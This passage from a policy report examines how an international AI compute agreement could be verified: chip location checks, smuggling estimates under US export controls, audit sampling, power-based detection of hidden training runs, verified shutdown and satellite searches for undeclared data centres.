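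An operator could also cheat by extracting the key from a chip in Shenzhen, for example, and installing it on a computer in Singapore, which could then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Key extraction is a greater concern for an international agreement than for export controls, because a government has more resources for it than most smugglers do.

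The method also cannot show why a chip fails to respond. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, on a ship or behind a strict firewall. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips cannot respond between export and installation, when many diversions take place. A rule that treated every unresponsive chip as diverted would produce constant false alarms, but smugglers could evade a rule that ignored unresponsive chips by disconnecting them.

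### How many chips to check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* estimated in 2023 that, assuming 2.5 billion chips in total, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation involving 100,000 chips, or 580,000 a year if the violation involved 10,000. The paper concluded that the direct costs of inspection would be lower than, or roughly similar to, those that states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that ordinary consumer chips could not be used to get around the rules.

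The number of chips to check is much lower if the rule covers only the world's 20.2 million or so advanced AI chips. For a diversion of 10,000 of them, the sampling formula used for nuclear containers gives

$$n \approx 20{,}200{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.1^{1/10{,}000}\right) \approx 4{,}650$$

Inspectors could protect against diversion in each state separately without checking more chips in total. The sample they need is proportional to the number of chips on the list, so if a state has a tenth of the world's chips, checking 465 of them gives a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000 there. If inspectors recognise a dummy only half the time, 4,650 checks give a 68% chance of detection. Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list, such as any that a state made in its own factories and did not register.

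Location checks can considerably reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to check in person. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, of which 800 have been smuggled and do not respond to location checks, and that 2% of the others fail to respond on any given day for ordinary reasons. Inspectors who sampled the whole registry would need to check about 290 chips for a 90% chance of selecting a smuggled one. But only about 2,800 chips are unresponsive, and 29% of those are smuggled, so inspectors who sampled only those would need to check seven. This advantage disappears if the smuggler can fake the responses.

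### What American export controls have revealed

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its efforts to enforce those restrictions are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip accounting. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) cites an estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone, which would be about 10% of China's capacity for training AI, or 40% on the higher estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

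The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe successful smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the method in an interview with Tavenner. Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and their combined total is the minimum estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS use statistical models to estimate how much has escaped notice. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known amount.

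Investigators can learn very little from trade records alone. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips shipped through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Elsewhere in its investigation, C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, $13.4 million would buy around 440 chips, about a thousandth of the 450,000 estimate. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, and a careful smuggler would avoid mentioning them.

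With a complete registry, inspectors would probably detect diversion on this scale by checking about 100 chips at random. If 450,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips were not where the registry placed them, a sample of that size would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Estimating how many were missing would require more checks. American officials cannot draw such a sample because they have no current list of chips. They also often lack the access needed to check foreign data centres.

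C4ADS linked Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and both the United States and Singapore have been investigating whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia's count may be accurate, but it is the seller's own statement about a major customer, and outsiders have no shared inventory to check it against.

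A newer kind of evidence comes from the AI models themselves. Before training, a developer fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the chip that generated them. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue reported that traces of this arrangement survive training (Fakti, *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*). He found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and his method correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had already disclosed it. This is good evidence of which type of chip a developer used, but not of where the chip was, since a Chinese company could have rented it in another country. Nor can investigators tell from a single model how many chips crossed a border.

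### Which checks are good enough

In 2026, CSET published an assessment of whether each method of checking location is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise says only physical inspections and signal delay currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The table compares these findings with the ratings by Avellar and Grunewald.

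| Method | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Signal delay | High | Yes |
| Sending chips in for inspection | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| Export documents | Low | – |
| Inventory software | – | No |
| GPS | – | No |

The main disagreement is over sending chips to an embassy for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly but warn that an owner could put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, or submit a replica. Their rating is reasonable if the embassy has staff who can spot a fake, which would require training and secure storage at every participating post. Until embassies have such staff, CSET's caution seems justified.

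CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and signal delay. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Avellar and Grunewald's figures help explain this result. They estimate that developing the necessary chip software would cost under $1 million and that running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is about the price of 410 chips, and the servers can check every connected chip repeatedly, whereas each inspection requires a trip.

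The comparison is a simulation, not a trial against real smugglers, and Feldgoise says that signal delay has serious limitations. He recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. He expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has since begun to require software that could provide such checks. Its Fleet Intelligence program runs on a customer's servers and sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. When the company first described the software in late 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made the software unlikely to stop smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install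 it.

In November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has given no timetable and has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

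The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million total. It covers a larger share of Nvidia's exports, because the total includes other companies' chips and chips in the United States, but Nvidia has not published that share. The software works with Hopper chips such as the H100, but it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Many of the chips already in foreign data centres would therefore have weaker protection against impersonation. The requirement applies only to companies that deal with Nvidia as neoclouds, but smugglers have often bought through resellers and shell companies.

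### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to enable, "to the maximum extent practicable", "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

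The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure is likely to become law, but both chambers still had to vote on the package and its final text was not yet public.

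How well the act would work depends largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and the committee's text also allows periodic audits at the customer's site. CSET judged that inventory software is not secure enough, so a company might comply with the law using a method that smugglers can defeat. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips from another site or set up replicas before the inspectors arrive.

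### Objections to tracking

The chip industry's main objection has been that tracking might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but weeks later it required foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is still untested against determined smugglers.

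Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair criticism of relying on location data to reveal misuse. It applies less to detecting diversion, because moving a chip registered in Singapore to Shenzhen breaks the rule no matter who uses it.

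Another concern is that tracking could give the United States control over other countries' computers. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, says the bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a remote off switch. That answers the fear of sabotage, but a foreign data centre would still send information about its equipment to an American company.

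Buyers of American chips may have to accept this as a condition of sale, but China would have no reason to accept it in an agreement between equals. The United States, in turn, would be very unlikely to let its own data centres report to servers run by a Chinese company. Each government would want landmark servers that the other could not tamper with. Some would have to be in the other country, close to its data centres, because a distant server can only narrow a chip's location to a wide area.

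## Checking what declared chips are used for

Registries and location checks can establish that all of a site's chips are present, but not what they are computing. The same chips can answer users' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next without any change to their serial numbers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that the operator's description of each computation is true and that the descriptions together account for everything the chips did. An operator could describe 95% of its work accurately and leave out the rest. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the missing 5% would be about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, six times MIRI's proposed limit for a training run.

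### Shavit's scheme

The idea of checking training runs against records made by the chips themselves goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.

1. During training, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, pauses the chip at random moments, in Shavit's example about once every ten days. The firmware copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. It stores the hash where the operator cannot alter it.
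2. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the whole model. Inspectors receive only a hash of the transcript. They cannot read the contents from it, but the developer can no longer change them unnoticed.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to identify the declared run that produced it.
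4. Inspectors re-run parts of that training on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. They start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data for a short stretch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two should match closely but not exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. A program on the same cluster then reads the transcript and reports whether the run broke the rule.

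One incriminating hash is enough, so inspectors can leave most chips alone. Suppose a run uses $k$ of an operator's $C$ chips, each chip logs $f$ copies a day on average, and inspectors visit every $T$ days. For a detection probability $p$, the number of chips they have to inspect over the whole run is

$$s \approx \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{k}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

The term $1-e^{-fT}$ is the chance that a chip has logged at least one copy since the last visit. With one copy every ten days and monthly visits, it is 95%. Shavit calculates that a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the operator has 100,000 H100s, inspectors need to examine 771 over that year, or about 63 a month, for a 90% chance of finding evidence. The violator would gain nothing by using 3,800 chips for one month, because 63 inspections in that month would give about the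 same chance. For a run at MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, inspectors would need to examine about 7,600 chips over the year.

The 90% chance of detection applies to the whole year-long run, but the chance in any one month is only 17%. The figures also assume that the run reaches at least twice the legal limit, because a copy from before the run passed the limit is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors could correct for this by planning around half the limit, which would double the number of inspections.

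Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. On the same assumptions, the 20.2 million advanced chips that now exist would need about 470 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The scheme depends on solving problems that Shavit left open. The hardest is probably verifying the transcript, because a government might be willing to spend more on faking one than it spent on the training, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. The firmware would also have to withstand tampering by an operator with unlimited access to the chip, which is why inspectors look for physical damage. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish from training. Until someone found one,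 some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could not verify what they were used for.

### What a random audit can find

Any scheme that logs work and re-runs samples of it relies on the same arithmetic. If a fraction $x$ of the logged segments contains forbidden work, $n$ random checks miss all of it with probability $(1-x)^n$. For a detection probability $p$, inspectors therefore need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-x)}$$

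If forbidden work fills 1% of the log's segments, 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding some of it, and 459 checks give a 99% chance. These numbers are almost the same whether the log has ten thousand segments or a billion.

The important quantity is the share, which depends on how much compute the violator needs and how large the site is. The table applies the formula to a year's work at a site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

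| Size of the forbidden run | Share of the site's work that year | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 79% | 2 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 7.9% | 28 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 0.79% | 290 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 0.079% | 2,900 |

So a random audit works very well for finding a very large run but becomes laborious as the threshold falls. The numbers also hold only if a check always exposes a false description. If a check exposes one only 80% of the time, the number of checks needed for a 1% share rises from 230 to 287.

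Honest operators will sometimes fail a check, because re-running a segment never reproduces the original exactly and inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate. If one honest segment in 200 fell outside the tolerance, a compliant operator would have a 68% chance of failing at least one check in an audit of 230 segments. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 2%. Inspectors would need to know this error rate before they treated a mismatch as evidence, and they would probably repeat any check that failed.

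The computing time needed for checks depends on how the operator divides the log into segments. If a segment is one chip's work for a day, 230 checks take 230 chip-days. If it is an hour's work by all 10,000 chips, the same number of checks takes about 96,000 chip-days, enough to occupy a trusted cluster of 260 H100s for a year. Shavit notes that operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

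The audit fails if the log is incomplete, because a run that the operator never logged cannot appear in the sample, however many segments inspectors check. Inspectors therefore need some evidence of what the chips did that doesn't come from the operator's log.

### Recognising training from its physical traces

A site's electricity use is one source of such evidence. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. In 2026 researchers began to measure how reliably an observer could use these differences to detect training that an operator tries to disguise.

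Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a program to classify them. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds the program had not seen before. The readings come from the operator's own chips, so the results apply to a hostile operator only if the hardware prevents tampering with the readings.

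An external sensor avoids this dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and classified five-second recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. For three of them, the classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised training, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an evader would need more chips or more time.

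A site with 100,000 chips would need many probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single meter on the whole site's supply could be enough. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of observation exposed at least 87% of such runs.

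At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day has 288 such periods. For the day-long test the rate was 0.1%, or one false alarm in 1,000 days. Inspectors would do better to wait for the day-long result, unless the site is large enough to finish a forbidden run within hours. The study's main weakness is that nobody has repeated it at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

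Even an accurate classifier is hard to use on its own when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors apply Rahman and Tajdari's error rates to 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training. They would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 3,060 lawful jobs, so 97% of the alarms would be false. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to re-run a flagged job before accusing anyone.

Knowing that a chip is being used for training is also not enough to tell whether the training is legal. A rule with a compute threshold permits small runs, so inspectors would still have to work out how much compute a run used. Much of reinforcement learning also looks like inference to an outside observer.

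### Asking whether the work matches the declaration

Inspectors could look for any activity that differs from what the operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it did its declared work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything that didn't match, without seeing any examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

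The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but the period was so short that the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many monitors raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

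An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have broken the rule. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The method also depends on the original recordings. If they leave out a type of lawful work, the monitor may sound almost constantly during that work, and inspectors will notice. The monitor may also fail to sound during real training if the recordings included forbidden work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training.

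The test involved one chip and one small model. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand, and the recordings would have to include every kind of work it does. No one has yet tried the method on a more varied load, so for now it seems best suited to sites that do a few repetitive jobs.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Inspectors can also use power as a budget. Every operation takes energy, so a site that has used no more electricity than its declared work requires cannot have done unlimited extra work. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a meter does not show these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. When energy is the limiting factor, the largest amount of hidden work that a reading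 cannot exclude is

$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{max}}-r_{\text{min}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{\Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\text{site}}}$$

as a share of $C_{\text{site}}$, the most work the site could do in the period in the declared number format. Here $h$ is the share of that capacity which the declared work uses, $r_{\text{max}}$ and $r_{\text{min}}$ are the most and least energy that one declared operation might take, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least that a hidden operation might take. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about the energy for everything else, such as cooling.

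Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of $\beta = 1.16$, which means the meter alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the site's entire declared capacity. This is possible because chips work faster in less precise formats. The worst case is a theoretical maximum, but in practice the researchers could hide at least 41%. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the agreement restricted how the operator used the chips, $\beta$ fell to 0.059 at best.

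Suppose the best case also held for a site with 10,000 H100s. Hidden work equal to 5.9% of the site's peak capacity would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 20 days but would take more than five years to reach $10^{26}$. A power budget could therefore support a rule with a high threshold, but it would be much too loose for MIRI's rule.

Re-running and metering also complement each other. Metering records all the work, including unlogged work that re-runs miss, but cannot identify it. Re-running a sampled job can confirm its description and shows how much energy the job should have taken, which narrows the range between $r_{\text{max}}$ and $r_{\text{min}}$.

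### Devices beside the chip

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, which could be recorded by a device on the cables between them that Baker and colleagues call a network tap. Inspectors could compare the recordings with the declared work, or re-run that work and see whether it produces the same traffic. Taps could provide much more detailed evidence than power meters, and some types would work with chips that operators already own. But each side has to believe that a tap records everything and leaks nothing.

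Recent designs try to reduce the trust this requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that it can be checked later. The design is schematic and leaves open how to decide whether the declared work was allowed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with a separate auditing environment that produces a report in an agreed format. Both sides need to trust only simple analogue parts that they can inspect. For the digital parts, the design relies on repeating computations, comparing the results and guarding the equipment.

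Either design would still need somewhere to re-run the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building it among the open challenges. The difficulty is partly political, since neither the United States nor China would readily load its best model onto a machine the other had helped build.

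### Functions inside the chip

A chip could report directly on its own work. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data during a computation and lets the chip confirm which software it is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale, but highly sensitive ones would require serious investment in security.

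The most useful chip function for a compute threshold would be a meter that counts operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block permits a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip to monitor every instruction and data transfer. The cheapest design reuses the performance counters that chips already have, but Ansari thinks it would be the weakest against a hostile operator because those counters are meant for finding faults.

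Ansari cites an estimate that full implementation would take 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips had the new functions. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The significant quantity could be much smaller by then. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in five and a half years, though it is uncertain whether the trend will last that long.

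Some functions would prevent misuse instead of recording it. Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as one option. MIRI suggests chips that can only run inference, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need very fast connections. Inspectors would have less to monitor under such restrictions, but they would first have to confirm that the restrictions were in place and still worked.

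### How ready the methods are

The table compares the four families. A dash means that the work described above gives no tested rates.

| Method | What inspectors measure | What it can show | Tested accuracy and false alarms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Whether a repeat gives the recorded result | That the sampled work matched its description | – | Needs a trusted cluster and better tests for faked records |
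| Classifying workloads | Power, current or the chip's own readings | That a chip was probably training or doing undeclared work | 98.9% detection with 3.06% false alarms from chip readings; at least 87% with 0.1% in a simulated day of site power | Tested on single chips and small servers; simulated for whole sites |
| Devices beside the chip | Data moving between chips or through a gateway | What went into and came out of a computation | – | Designs |
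| Functions inside the chip | Operations, software and copies of the model | How much a chip computed and with what program | – | Confidential computing is on sale; metering needs years of development |

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware, are the least mature. The available tools, such as cloud companies' billing records, work best when the operator cooperates.

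This is broadly right, but part of it is out of date. Ansari wrote that no published study gave false alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against evasion. The four classification studies above, all from June 2026 or later, provide early figures for both. Classification is now the best-measured family, but the same researchers built both the disguises and the detectors. A government with secret methods and a large budget might hide training better than they did. The field is growing quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-running, physical sensors and cryptographic proofs.

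Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three are technical: functions inside the chip, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running computations. They expect that a determined state could circumvent these until research progresses substantially. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little preparation, since running thousands of chips for months requires a large workforce that may notice what is going on. But their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

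An agreement that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people, inspections and relatively simple sensors. Inspectors could not credibly state the probability of detecting misuse at a hostile site, whereas the IAEA can do this for a store of plutonium.

### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot determine what a chip is doing, they can ask the operator to switch it off. They then only have to check that it stays off, which is far easier than identifying its workload.

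According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre with some unverified computing would have to argue that there are "not enough unverified chip hours remaining" for a violation. Suppose inspectors can account for 8,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s. The other 2,000 could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two weeks. To keep a year's unverified work below that amount, the operator would have to switch off all but 79 of them.

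Power meter readings are much less ambiguous for these chips than for working ones. With no declared work, $h$ is zero, so the first term in the formula for $\beta$ disappears and only the uncertainty about other equipment remains. If the operator put the 1,921 chips on their own circuit and disconnected it, the meter should read zero. Restarting them all at full load would draw about 1.3 megawatts, since an H100 can draw 700 watts. Seals on the switches and racks would provide a second check.

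Idle chips that are still plugged in are harder to monitor than disconnected ones, because they draw some power and can start work at once. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm while a single chip idled for 8.35 hours. Disconnecting the power is therefore better than relying on a promise to leave the chips idle.

Inspectors also have to learn about a restart early enough to respond. With 1,921 chips, a daily reading would leave about two weeks before the site reached $10^{24}$ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach that total in seven hours, probably too soon for governments to act even on an immediate alarm. Removing the chips and sealing them in storage would be safer at such a site. Inspectors could then count them as they count cans of plutonium, and the operator would need days or weeks to reinstall them.

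Switching chips off also stops lawful work. At about $30,000 each, the 1,921 chips would be some $58 million of idle equipment, which newer models would soon make obsolete. Verified shutdown therefore makes most sense for an agreement to pause large-scale training, or for a minority of chips that inspectors have no other way to check. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that the scheme requires. Under an agreement, owners of such chips could either switch them off or accept external monitors.

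## Finding data centres that were never declared

Seals, meters and power switches are useful only at sites that inspectors know about. For sites that a state never declared, inspectors would most like to know their detection rate:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{hidden sites found}}{\text{hidden sites found} + \text{hidden sites missed}}$$

Nobody can observe how many undeclared data centres a search has missed. The IAEA has the same problem with secret nuclear plants, and it sets no detection probability for them. Inspectors can test a search method on data centres whose locations they already know and assume that it would work about as well on undeclared ones. This assumption is optimistic, because hardly anyone has tried to hide the known ones.

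### How the test-ban network measures itself

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has to detect any that are not announced. It runs a worldwide network of sensors for waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By 30 June 2025, the CTBTO had installed 301 of the stations and certified that 292 met its specifications (CTBTO, 2025). Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* puts the number of certified facilities in November 2025 at 307 out of 337, or 91%.

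The CTBTO can give such a figure because it knows how many facilities it planned. It can also test the network against real events. The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. Six tests are a small sample, consistent with a true detection rate as low as 54%, and they exclude any test that nobody declared or noticed. But the stations also regularly record earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, which seismologists can use to estimate the smallest explosion the network would detect in a given region.

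The equivalent for data centres would be the smallest site that a search should find, measured in megawatts or H100-equivalents. Data centres are harder to find than explosions in that searchers have to pick them out among millions of buildings, whereas an explosion sends its signal to the sensors. But a data centre takes months to build and stays where it is, so searchers can look again.

The test-ban treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO runs its monitoring network anyway, and the network's long-term upkeep was a central concern in 2025, according to CTBTO (2026). States could likewise start searching for large data centres, and measuring how well they find them, before they agree on any limit.

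### Three problems, and where each becomes unmanageable

Koopmanschap and Barten, whose comparison of thresholds appeared earlier, provide the most detailed analysis of how the size of a site affects the search. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute rule into three sub-problems:

- preventing "escape from the control regime", which means that nobody uses monitored chips for a violation;
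- preventing "uncontrolled resource acquisition", which means that all new chips go to monitored sites;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody monitors.

Each measure is assessed for its "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold or site size at which it stops working. Thresholds may have to fall, so a measure that works today may stop working within a few years.

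They find no such point for monitored sites. Inspectors monitor each chip and, as a last resort, can have the whole building shut down. A lower threshold means more people could break the rule, which makes monitoring more expensive but not impossible. Controlling new chips should also remain feasible while so few firms can make them. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and in the worst case governments could halt production. If the threshold fell far enough, a secret chip factory might become feasible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

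Smaller hidden data centres are harder to recognise, and more buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties control all new chips, they need to search only when the agreement begins, since the hidden stock can no longer grow. That is a large assumption, given that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export controls. Their paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

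### What a site looks like from above

A satellite image may show a data centre's cooling equipment, though it does not show the chips. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes of site, and how long each would take to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar sites | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
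|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325–30,000 data centres worldwide | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of US businesses | 290 days |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a lot of cooling but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with a tenth of that capacity has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's, and one with a hundredth has no distinctive features on the outside.

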